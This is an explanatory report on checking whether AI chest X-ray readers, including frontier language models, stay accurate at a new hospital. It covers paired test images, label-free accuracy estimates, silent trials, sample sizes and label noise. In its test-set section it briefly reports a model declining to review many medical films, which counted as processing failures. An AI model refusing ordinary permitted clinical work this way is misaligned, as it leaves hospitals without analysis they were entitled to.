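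Paired imaging of people is much harder. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of ways to make scans from different machines comparable, describes it as direct and reliable but often costly and limited by the number of volunteers. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the largest such datasets. Twenty healthy people travelled between sites in Oxford and Nottingham, and each had a brain scan on six of eight MRI machines.

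Nine of them also had five extra scans on one of the machines. These repeats provide a baseline for how much measurements vary when the machine stays the same. Other differences remain, because the first half of the study took more than two years and the software on both Philips machines changed during that time.

*Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025) shows why repeat scans on the same scanner matter, using 15 sessions from another travelling-subject dataset. A program estimated the volume of the left hippocampus, a small brain structure. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.01 cm³ over five days on one scanner and 0.10 cm³ across other scanners and sites. Without the same-scanner figure, nobody could tell whether the larger variation came from the scanners or from the program.

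Scans of healthy volunteers can reveal unstable measurements and false alarms, but not missed disease. To avoid giving patients extra radiation, the hospital could X-ray a phantom, an object made to imitate a chest, on both machines. This would show differences in sharpness and noise but reveal very little about how well the model works on sick patients.

### Whether simulated damage predicts real damage

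In Taori and colleagues' 2020 tests, photograph classifiers that coped well with artificial changes often did no better than others on natural ones. Later results are mixed. In Mohammad and Younis's sticker tests, a digital edit predicted the effect of the real cue well only if it closely resembled that cue.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on X-rays with simulated artefacts and on retinal photographs with real ones. In both tests, the Claude models became less accurate but more sensitive, probably because they mistook artefacts for disease. This is a small piece of evidence that simulated artefacts can predict the type of error real ones cause. The drops in accuracy can't be compared in size, because the images and diseases were different. The clear and flawed retinal photographs were also separate sets, so the flawed ones may have been harder for other reasons.

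The Scottish breast-screening case, in which a software update tripled the detection program's recall rate, is the strongest evidence against relying on simulation. Nobody could have simulated that change without knowing what the update did to the images, and adding noise or blur might not have had a similar effect.

A bad result in a realistic simulation is therefore good evidence against a model, while a good result is only weak evidence for it. Simulations are most useful when the tester knows what will change and can copy it closely. If a model does well in simulations of an unfamiliar X-ray machine, the hospital should conclude only that it can handle the changes that were simulated.

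### A test set for the chest films

The hospital needs films for which reliable labels already exist. The tested hospital's own evaluation set is the obvious source, because the model's accuracy on it is known. A reasonable target is 200 films with a pneumothorax, 200 with an effusion and 200 with neither, each from a different patient. If 12% of answers turn wrong and 4% turn right, about 200 pairs give roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the loss. The hospital would then run up to six versions of each film:

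| Image | Prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | Usual | Starting accuracy |
| Original file again | Usual | Noise floor |
| Original file | Reworded, same meaning | Sensitivity to wording |
| New hospital's windowing, compression and size | Usual | Change of export |
| Original detector data processed with the new hospital's software, if available | Usual | Change of image processing |
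| Phone photo of a monitor, if doctors will send these | Usual | Re-capture |

All six versions can share one set of labels, so the extra versions cost little. Güzel and colleagues paid about $25 to $45 per 5,000 requests for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, 3,600 requests would cost less than $35, though a model that reasons at length may cost more. Collecting the films and taking the photos costs the most.

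The hospital should run all versions of each image on the same day and use a single model version throughout, if the provider allows it. Otherwise, an update to the model could be mistaken for an effect of the image. The hospital should also count refusals separately here, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to process 122 of Güzel and colleagues' 5,000 films, mostly because it declined to review a medical file. Across the three models, failures were more common on films with several tubes, which are typical of intensive care.

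A radiologist should also read a sample of the altered films without knowing the original labels. If the model misses a small pneumothorax that the radiologist can still see, a different model might detect it. If the radiologist can't see it either, the new process has destroyed the information, and changing the model won't help.

### Reading the changed answers

Suppose the hospital starts with a pilot of 100 films and compares the original files with the new export. Of the 100 answers, 12 turn from right to wrong and 4 turn from wrong to right:

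| | Right on the new export | Wrong on the new export |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 78 | 12 |
| Wrong on the original | 4 | 6 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. McNemar's test checks whether a net loss like this could be due to chance. It ignores the 84 films on which the model was right both times or wrong both times, because they reveal nothing about the direction of change. If the new export made no difference to accuracy, each of the other 16 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

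p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] ÷ 2¹⁶ = 5,034 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.077

Here C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k films out of 16. A p-value of 0.077 is suggestive but above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A common shortcut, (12 − 4)² ÷ (12 + 4) = 4, gives a p-value of about 0.046, just under the cutoff. The exact test is safer with so few changes.

The best estimate for the new export is a loss of 8 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from almost no loss to about 16 points, so the hospital should not conclude that the export is harmless. With 200 films and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8 and the p-value about 0.007.

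Random changes between runs don't bias this test, because a plain repeat is as likely to turn a right answer wrong as a wrong answer right. In GPT-5-mini's repeat on the American questions, 22 answers turned wrong and 15 turned right, which gives a p-value of 0.32. Random changes do make real losses harder to detect. They also add to the total number of changes, so the hospital should compare the 16 changes with the number from its own plain repeat before attributing them all to the export.

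The test gives misleading results if the hospital uses only films that the model got right the first time. Those answers can only stay right or turn wrong, so random variation alone looks like a drop in accuracy. GPT-5-mini was right on about 338 questions in its first run, and the 22 that later turned wrong would have looked like a 6.5% loss even though nothing had changed.

The overall result can also hide a serious problem with one type of error. Suppose 50 of the 100 films show a pneumothorax. Among these, the new export causes 10 new misses and corrects 1 old one. Among the other 50, it causes 2 new false alarms and removes 3 old ones. Sensitivity falls by 18 percentage points (p-value about 0.01), while specificity rises by 2 points. The hospital should plan to analyze the two groups separately before it sees the results, because testing many changes and subgroups will eventually produce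 a low p-value by chance. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 40%.

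## Estimating accuracy at a new site without labels

Paired images show only the effects of changes that a tester can reproduce. The new hospital's own films reflect all the changes at once, but they have no reference labels. Several methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy from its answers on such unlabelled images, usually with labelled images from the site where the model was already tested.

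*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every kind of shift. Suppose the new hospital's films more often show a faint haze at the base of the lungs. Its patients may have more small effusions, or its machine may add haze to healthy chests. The images and the model's answers could be identical in both cases, but the correct answers would differ. Every estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how images and labels changed together that unlabelled films can't confirm.

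### Using the model's confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence in its own answers. If the average is 88% and the model is well calibrated at the new site, about 88% of its answers should be right. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, give an X-ray classifier at a new hospital as a motivating case, although they ran their tests on photographs. They found average confidence too optimistic and proposed a correction, the difference of confidences:

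predicted accuracy = accuracy at the tested site − (average confidence there − average confidence at the new site)

Suppose the model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence at the tested hospital, and 88% average confidence at the new one. Because confidence is 7 points lower, the predicted accuracy is also 7 points lower, at 83%. This assumes that the model is overconfident by 5 points at both hospitals. In Shakir and colleagues' skin-lesion study, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 21 points on phone photos. If all of that gap was overconfidence, this method would have overestimated accuracy by about 15 points.

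Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses confidence only to sort the films. Using labelled films from the tested site, the tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of films below it equals the model's error rate there. The predicted error rate at the new site is the share of its films that fall below the same threshold. For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of films at the tested site, the tester sets the threshold so that 10% of the films there fall below it. If 25% of the new site's films fall below that threshold, the predicted error rate is 25% and the predicted accuracy is 75%.

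The films below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. The estimate is right as long as the correct answers below the threshold are as numerous as the wrong answers above it:

| Per 1,000 films | Tested hospital | New hospital, estimate correct | New hospital, more confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below threshold, right | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Below threshold, wrong | 60 | 150 | 150 |
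| Above threshold, right | 860 | 650 | 560 |
| Above threshold, wrong | 40 | 100 | 190 |
| Predicted accuracy | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 75% | 66% |

In the last column, the new hospital stamps "ICU" on 90 clear films, and the model wrongly reports an effusion on each one with confidence above the threshold. Predicted accuracy therefore stays at 75% while true accuracy falls to 66%. The model's confidence could be the same in both of the new hospital's columns, so collecting more unlabelled films would not reveal the difference in accuracy.

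In a simplified mathematical model, Garg and colleagues showed that ATC still estimates accuracy correctly when a shortcut becomes less reliable, provided that the genuine evidence is as strong as before. But if the clearest cases disappear, as they might at a hospital where most pneumothoraces are small, ATC overestimates accuracy.

On natural variants of the ImageNet photographs, the best version of ATC misestimated accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the other two methods. When the pictures showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, the average error rose to between 7 and 18 points for ATC, depending on the collection, and to between 22 and 30 for the average confidence method.

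### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Another group of methods compares many models instead of examining one. The mammography encoders that did best at their original site usually did best elsewhere too, and *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in experiments with more than 3,000 models. The models' original accuracy explained 98% of the variation in their accuracy on satellite images from later years. A line fitted to the original and new accuracies of many models could therefore predict another model's new accuracy from its original one, but fitting the line requires labels from the new site.

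The line also failed on the one change of hospital in their tests. On Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for estimating the line without new labels. The method uses agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks followed nearly the same line.

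Suppose three pairs of models agree on 90%, 80% and 70% of films at the tested hospital, and on 80%, 70% and 62% at the new one. The method first converts each percentage with the probit function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The three points then fall almost exactly on a line:

converted value at the new hospital = 0.71 × converted value at the tested hospital − 0.07

A model with 85% accuracy at the tested hospital has a converted value of 1.04. The line gives 0.71 × 1.04 − 0.07 = 0.67, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 75%.

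The method also includes its own warning. If the agreement points don't fall on a line, accuracy probably doesn't either, and the tester can see this without labels. The table shows the average error of each method in percentage points, for at least 150 models per row:

| Change | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | Agreement on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog | 4.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
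| Satellite images, later years | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 13.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 5.5 |

Agreement was close to a line for the first two changes but not for the last two, so the check would have flagged the cases with larger errors.

A hospital can't easily use this method with frontier models. Baek and colleagues' networks all learned the task from the same training set, and the method relied on their accuracy on images similar to that set. GPT, Claude and Gemini have no known training set in common, and there are too few of them to show clearly whether the points form a line.

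### Reweighting known groups of patients

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) has the user draw on existing knowledge of the two sites to divide the images into groups, or slices, that may be more or less common at the new site, such as films with and without a chest drain. The method then reweights the labelled images from the tested site so that each slice has the same share as at the new site.

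Suppose the model is right on 80% of films crowded with tubes and on 95% of the rest. Crowded films make up 20% of films at the tested hospital and 60% at the new one. Each crowded film gets a weight of 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3, and every other film gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5. Accuracy at the tested hospital is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 95% = 92%, and predicted accuracy at the new one is 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 95% = 86%.

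This method works with any frontier model, because it needs only a record of which answers were right at the tested hospital. It assumes that the model does equally well on crowded films at both hospitals. If the new machine also blurs them, the 86% estimate is too high. The method can't predict anything for a slice that the tested hospital never had, such as children. The estimate can also depend heavily on a few films. With 400 labelled films, the 80 crowded ones would determine 60% of it.

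Mandoline's estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard reweighting methods when the slices captured the whole shift, and at most twice as accurate when the slices missed part of a large shift. Ward, machine, patient position and the presence of tubes would be sensible first slices for the chest films.

### When the line reverses

A model that relies on a shortcut, such as an "ICU" stamp, can be more accurate than another model at one hospital but less accurate at a second. If most models that do well at the tested site do so by using a shortcut, the line relating accuracy at the two sites can slope downwards.

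Models that do better on familiar images usually do better on new ones, and a shortcut alone does not seem to reverse this trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut, a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, the trend held. The team then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. The networks that did better on familiar images now did worse on new ones. When training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors, the relationship was positive again, though weaker.

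A network that memorises a wrong label has to use irrelevant details of the image, and those details change at a new site. In a simpler experiment with noisy labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data. The labels in chest X-ray collections are also noisy, though probably much less so. The result is most relevant to a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own reports.

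Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, also found several real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. They warn that choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the best ones in such cases.

### How the methods compare

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods on 29 test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracy. The table shows four of the methods:

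| Test set | ATC | Difference of confidences | Model agreement | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated damage to small photographs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.75 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 0.78 |

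Earlier studies had mostly used simulated damage, and all four methods did well on it. On the two medical sets, ATC was of little use, and the models with the highest agreement-based estimates tended to perform worst. Agreement had the smallest error on Camelyon17 in Baek and colleagues' test. However, that study used different models, and estimates can be fairly close on average but still rank models in the wrong order.

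The CheXpert row shows how an average can hide a subgroup's results. Yu and colleagues tested only on ill women, a group on which such models are known to do badly. Because every patient was ill, accuracy here is the same as sensitivity. They suspect that the models had learned shortcuts involving race and sex and were confidently wrong. The methods did much better on subgroups of another image collection that had no strong shortcut, which supports this explanation. The 30 CheXpert models came from only six training recipes, so they are weaker evidence than 30 unrelated models would be.

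The dispersion score measures how far apart a model's features are for images that it puts in different classes. It did well on both medical sets, but one of ten methods could easily do that by luck, and it had a correlation of −0.85 on a set of online comments. It also needs the model's features, which a hospital that rents a frontier model can't normally see.

### Medical images and large generative models

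Some medical results are more encouraging. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests estimation methods on artificially altered heart images from the two rarest classes. Average confidence was off by 15.1 points, but calibrating confidence separately for each class reduced the error to 4.4 points. ATC was off by about 3 points with or without this calibration. Artificial changes are the easy case in ODP-Bench, so the errors may be larger at a new hospital.

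*Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025) reports accurate estimates on six datasets for models that outline structures in medical images. These results may not carry over to flagging pneumothorax, because an outline contains far more information than a yes-or-no answer. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) is closer to the hospital's problem, since it ranks chest X-ray encoders at a new institution. But it produces only a ranking, and it describes estimating performance on unlabelled data as an open problem.

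The best evidence on generative models comes from Mohammad and Younis, who compared Shift-Reliance Alignment with nine label-free estimators on open models. On questions about random objects, choosing the most confident model gave an error 1.9 points higher than the best model's, compared with 4.3 points for a random choice. On OpenImages photographs where the scene usually suggested an object that was absent, choosing the most confident model gave an error 12.0 points higher than the best model's, slightly worse than the 11.1 points for a random choice.

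Text pasted into the image did the most damage. When the text was a sentence denying that a visible object was there, the misled models had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images. From this drop, the difference-of-confidences method would predict an accuracy loss of only about 8 points. In the worst case, confidence-based methods chose models whose error was more than 40 points higher than the best model's.

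Methods designed for CLIP and similar models don't help with GPT or Claude. For example, *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares how a model arranges unlabelled images with how it arranges the names of the possible answers. This requires a shared set of features for images and text, which generative models lack. It also ranks models rather than estimating their accuracy.

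### When the interface returns only text

Many interfaces to frontier models give no probabilities, so the hospital can instead ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and use that number in ATC. However, models may give the same few round numbers repeatedly. If a model's lowest stated confidence is 85, and 30% of films get that number, no threshold will have exactly 10% of films below it. Models may also fail to report doubt, as they did on Mayer and colleagues' images of rare anatomy. The hospital should first check, on labelled films from the tested site, that right answers get higher stated confidence than wrong ones.

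A new site can also ask the model the same question several times and use the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. With five repeats of a yes-or-no question, that share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so ten or more repeats would work better. Repetition shows when a model's answers vary, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently, such as GPT-5-mini's (August 2025) wrong answers to the hardest Vietnamese chest X-ray questions.

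Comparing different models is more informative, because it provides a limit that doesn't depend on the type of shift. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. It follows that

average error of the two models = half the share of disagreements + share of films on which both are wrong

Suppose both models are wrong on 10% of films at the tested hospital and disagree on 12%. Then both must be wrong on the same 4%. If they disagree on 24% of films at the new hospital, their average error there is at least 12%, whatever has changed. If both are still wrong on the same 4%, the average is 16%. But measuring the share on which both are wrong requires labels. If the new export erases the edge of the collapsed lung, both models might miss the same cases, and disagreement could stay at 12% while each model's error rose to 25%.

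Models that share training data are likely to make the same errors. Two developers may have used the same public chest X-ray collections, including any wrong labels, and the same web pages, in which a drain usually accompanies a pneumothorax. Some developers also train on other models' answers. In the example, independent errors would have coincided on only 1% of films instead of 4%. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates the error rate of two networks trained on the same data as the rate at which they disagree. On unfamiliar subtypes, its estimates were off by 21 to 30 percentage points.

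### What the estimates can be used for

A fall in predicted accuracy is a good reason to label films. With 500 films, chance alone would move ATC's predicted error rate of 10% to between about 7% and 13%, so a result of 25% means something has changed. A normal result is much weaker evidence that accuracy has held, because these estimates miss confident errors and errors that models share.

The estimates can't yet replace labels. On tissue from a new hospital, the best method in Baek and colleagues' test was off by 5.5 percentage points on average. Labelling 100 randomly chosen images would give an average error of at most about 4 points, whatever the model's true accuracy. The estimates also predict overall accuracy rather than sensitivity. When effusions are rare, a model can miss all of them and still have high accuracy.

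Labels from other sites help only partly. Guillory and colleagues fitted their correction to image sets with known accuracy. When Garg and colleagues did the same with familiar subtypes of animals, the method's average error on unfamiliar subtypes fell from 24 to 13 points, but ATC's was 10 points without that fitting. The relationship between confidence and accuracy differed between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes, so even a ranking of sites can be wrong if some have a new machine and others have new kinds of patient.

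A hospital group that wants to use one model at ten sites could run it on unlabelled films from each site and start labelling where predicted accuracy is lowest or disagreement with a second model is highest. It should also label films from one or two of the other sites, chosen at random, in case the model gives wrong answers with high confidence there. If the group has only one new site, a predicted accuracy of 75% is a reason to postpone deployment until someone has labelled a sample. Even a prediction of 90% doesn't justify skipping the labelling.

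## Checking the prediction on a labelled local sample

A labelled sample from the new hospital can show whether the forecast was right if it contains enough films with each finding. Someone has to record the forecast beforehand, because almost any result can seem expected in hindsight.

### Recording the prediction

The hospital should write down a range for each finding and each type of error, along with the worst result it would accept. For the chest films, the record might look like this:

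| | Tested hospital | Prediction for the new hospital | Limit for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.92 | At least 0.80 |
| Effusion, flags per 100 films | 26 | 10 to 30 | At most 15 |
| Pneumothorax, sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.88 | At least 0.80 |
| Pneumothorax, flags per 100 films | 8 | 5 to 20 | At most 10 |

The hospital bases its predictions on the evidence but sets the limits by clinical judgement. The record should also specify the model version, the exact prompt, the number of films to label and who makes the decision. Counting flags requires no labels, so the hospital can check two of the four predictions within days.

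### Running the model silently

*STEP* (2026) describes silent trials, in which a frozen model runs on live clinical data where the hospital plans to use it, but clinicians don't see its answers. This tests the model with the real export, request notes and mix of patients without affecting care.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection but 0.50 on new patients, where it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new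 images to JPEGs before running the model, AUROC rose to 0.84.

Specificity at the team's threshold was still only 26%, compared with 69% originally. The team then added the trial's images to the training data and ran a second silent trial on other patients, which gave an AUROC of 0.92 and a specificity of 52%. A test on archived images could have missed the original fault if the archive had stored them as JPEGs.

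Live trials also reveal problems with timing. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, ran a pneumothorax alert silently across 12 American hospitals. Six alerts fired for patients who did not meet the criteria, because their location and earlier imaging reports had reached the record system late. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that slow computer systems at the clinics delayed a language-model tool's advice, a problem that testing before deployment had not revealed.

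A silent trial measures accuracy only if someone labels the cases. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Relatively few reported checking the model's output against what was true of the local patients, and there were no formal guidelines for running these trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduces an international group that aims to write such guidelines.

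### How many films to label

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval:

films needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (margin² × prevalence)

To measure a sensitivity near 0.90 to within 5 percentage points, the part without prevalence is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138.3. The hospital therefore needs 139 films that show an effusion. If it draws films at random, the total depends on how common effusions are:

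| Margin | Films with an effusion | Random films at 20% prevalence | Random films at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 175 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 139 | 695 | 6,950 |
| 3 points | 385 | 1,925 | 19,250 |

When the finding is rare, measuring specificity takes far fewer films than measuring sensitivity. At 2% prevalence, 142 random films contain about 139 without an effusion, enough to measure a specificity near 0.90 to within 5 percentage points.

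Each finding needs its own sample-size calculation. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a trial of a test for several respiratory infections, based its sample size on an average prevalence of 10%. Using an average did not guarantee enough cases of the rarer infections, so the protocol allowed for stored and artificial specimens.

Even a large sample can contain few positives. Huang and colleagues' alert was meant to flag only unexpected pneumothoraces that called for action, and 97,651 radiographs contained just 33 of them. The alert detected 24, a sensitivity of 73% with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 85%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a smaller sample of 346 chest films with four pneumothoraces, of which the software found three. The software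 was right 99.7% of the time when it reported no pneumothorax, but software that never reported one would have been right 98.8% of the time.

A perfect score also has a margin of error. If the model misses none of n positive films, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. Zero misses in 60 positive films therefore means that the miss rate is probably below 5%. A model that misses 5% of effusions would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding all 60, but a 36% chance of a perfect score on only 20 films.

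All these figures assume independent films, but patients in intensive care may have a bedside film every day. If the model misses an effusion on Monday, it will probably miss the same one on Tuesday. The simplest solution is to draw one film per patient at random.

### Labelling more of the likely positives

The hospital can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the films that are likely to show the finding, then weighting the results so that each group counts in proportion to its true size. Suppose it has run the model on 20,000 films, about 2% of which show an effusion. It sorts them into three groups and labels 2,700:

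| Group | Films | Labelled | Effusions found | Films each label stands for | Estimated effusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags an effusion | 2,320 | 400 | 62 | 5.8 | 360 |
| No flag, but the radiology report or a second model mentions one | 1,680 | 1,100 | 24 | 1.5 | 37 |
| Neither | 16,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 360 ÷ (360 + 37 + 0), or about 91%. The margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points, the same as with 6,950 random films. The saving would be smaller if the second group contained fewer of the missed effusions.

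*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that sorting cases poorly into score bands makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because a person still labels the sampled cases. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling by score band cut the typical error in estimated sensitivity from 0.034 to 0.014.

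Without the weights, the result can be badly wrong. The raw counts in the table would give a sensitivity of 62 ÷ 86, or 72%, which is too low. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the raw figure is too high. A program flagged 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. The raw sensitivity was 94%, but the weighted sensitivity was 62%, because each of the three missed cases found among the unflagged patients represented 20 patients.

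Large weights also make the estimate unstable. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a screening programme in which 400 people had a normal scan and doctors checked 40 of them. The corrected sensitivity was 77% if two of those 40 had cancer and 87% if only one did. In the chest-film example, one effusion among the 1,200 films in the last group would lower the estimate from 91% to 88%. This is why that group needs so many labels, even though nearly all will be negative.

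### Errors in the reference labels

The people who label the films should not see the model's answers, because a flag may persuade a doubtful reader that a faint line is a pneumothorax. Huang and colleagues hid their alerts, but some radiologists could use the same model's draft reports while writing the final reports that served as labels, so those labels were not fully independent of the model.

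A label can also be wrong because the film doesn't show enough. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used CT scans to label films of patients lying on their backs. The software found 97% of the large pneumothoraces but only 45% of those up to 35 mm at their widest. Labels read from the films would probably have hidden some of those misses. CT labels also have a weakness, because doctors don't choose patients for CT at random.

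Hospitals increasingly have a language model read the radiology reports and produce the labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated what mistakes in such labels do to a test. At 10% prevalence, a perfect imaging model appeared to have a sensitivity of only 53% when the labeller's specificity was 90%. Among 1,000 films, the labeller wrongly marks 90 of the 900 clear ones as positive, and the imaging model correctly leaves those 90 alone. It therefore seems to have found only 100 of 190 positives. (The paper's abstract links the 53% to a labeller specificity of 95%, but that would give 69%.)

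The problem is worse for rarer findings. At 2% prevalence, a labeller with 99% specificity would make a perfect model look 67% sensitive. Checking a modest number of reports can't rule out an error this large. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) sensibly froze the labelling prompts before checking them on 200 reports annotated by radiologists. But if the chest-film hospital checked 200 random reports and found no false positives, the false-positive rate could still be 1.5% by the rule of three, which would make a perfect model look less than 60% sensitive.

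False positive labels cause most of the error, so a radiologist should re-read every film labelled positive, plus a random sample of those labelled negative. Re-reading only the films on which the model and the label disagree would overstate the model's accuracy, because it would miss the errors they share.

### An audit at three institutions

The most relevant test of this kind on chest films is an August 2026 audit of three open models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, tested MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B and LLaVA-Med 7B on six findings, including pneumothorax and pleural effusion. They used two elicitation formats, a written report covering all the findings and a separate yes-or-no question for each. Together, these produced more than 345,000 judgments on films from three collections:

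| Collection | Patients | Share of scored films with each finding |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | American, intensive care | 19% to 97% |
| OpenI | American, outpatients | 0.4% to 9.7% |
| PadChest | Spanish, regional hospital | 0.1% to 9.3% |

With written reports, error rates varied widely by site and finding. CheXagent's false-positive rate was 56 percentage points higher at MIMIC-CXR than at OpenI for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 17.5 points higher for pleural effusion. At MIMIC-CXR, it missed between 8% and 44% of positives, depending on the finding. At PadChest, it missed every positive for five findings and 89% of positives for the sixth. MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 judgments at PadChest. Some of these comparisons rest on very few films, and one finding had only six positives.

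The collections also label their films differently, which alone could make a model's error rate appear to change. But labelling can't explain why two models changed in different ways on the same films with the same labels. Of 17 significant differences in false-positive rate between sites, only six appeared in both MedGemma and CheXagent. A hospital can't assume that if one model raises false alarms at a site, another will too.

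The answers also depended on whether the models wrote reports or answered yes-or-no questions. MedGemma's failure to report findings at PadChest occurred only in written reports. LLaVA-Med marked every finding absent in its reports and every finding present when asked yes or no, so its answers did not depend on the film in either format. MedGemma gave the same answer in both formats 89.7% of the time, but mostly because it usually answered "absent". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20.

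These are small open models, and frontier models may be more stable. The labels are also imperfect. One researcher re-read 150 studies, chosen to include many suspected errors, and agreed only moderately with the collections' labels (kappa 0.50). The audit measured agreement with each institution's labels, not clinical accuracy.

### Estimating reliability from a few answers

Yu and colleagues also asked how well a few local labels can show which of a model's answers to trust. They grouped the answers by finding and direction, such as "effusion present" or "effusion absent". With only 25 to 200 labelled answers in total, some groups have just a handful.

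Suppose five labelled films got the answer "effusion present", and the label agrees with three. The raw rate of 60% is very uncertain. A Beta-Binomial estimate combines it with prior experience, expressed as imaginary earlier cases:

estimated reliability = (right answers + a) ÷ (all answers + a + b)

If results from other groups and hospitals suggest a reliability of about 80%, the prior weights might be a = 16 right answers and b = 4 wrong ones. With 3 right out of 5 in the local sample, the estimate is (3 + 16) ÷ (5 + 20) = 0.76. With 30 right out of 50, it falls to (30 + 16) ÷ (50 + 20) = 0.66, because the larger local sample counts for more.

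The size of the prior, a + b, depends on how much reliability varies between groups. If μ is the average reliability and v its variance, then a + b = μ(1 − μ) ÷ v − 1. An average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.087 give the value of 20 used here. If reliability varied more, the prior would be smaller and local results would move the estimate further.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with others by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimated chance that an answer is right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better:

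| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always use the Beta-Binomial estimate | 0.0853 |
| Always use a simple model fitted only to local labels | 0.0855 |
| Choose among seven methods by their results at the other sites | 0.1083 |
| Use one average reliability for all answers | 0.1177 |

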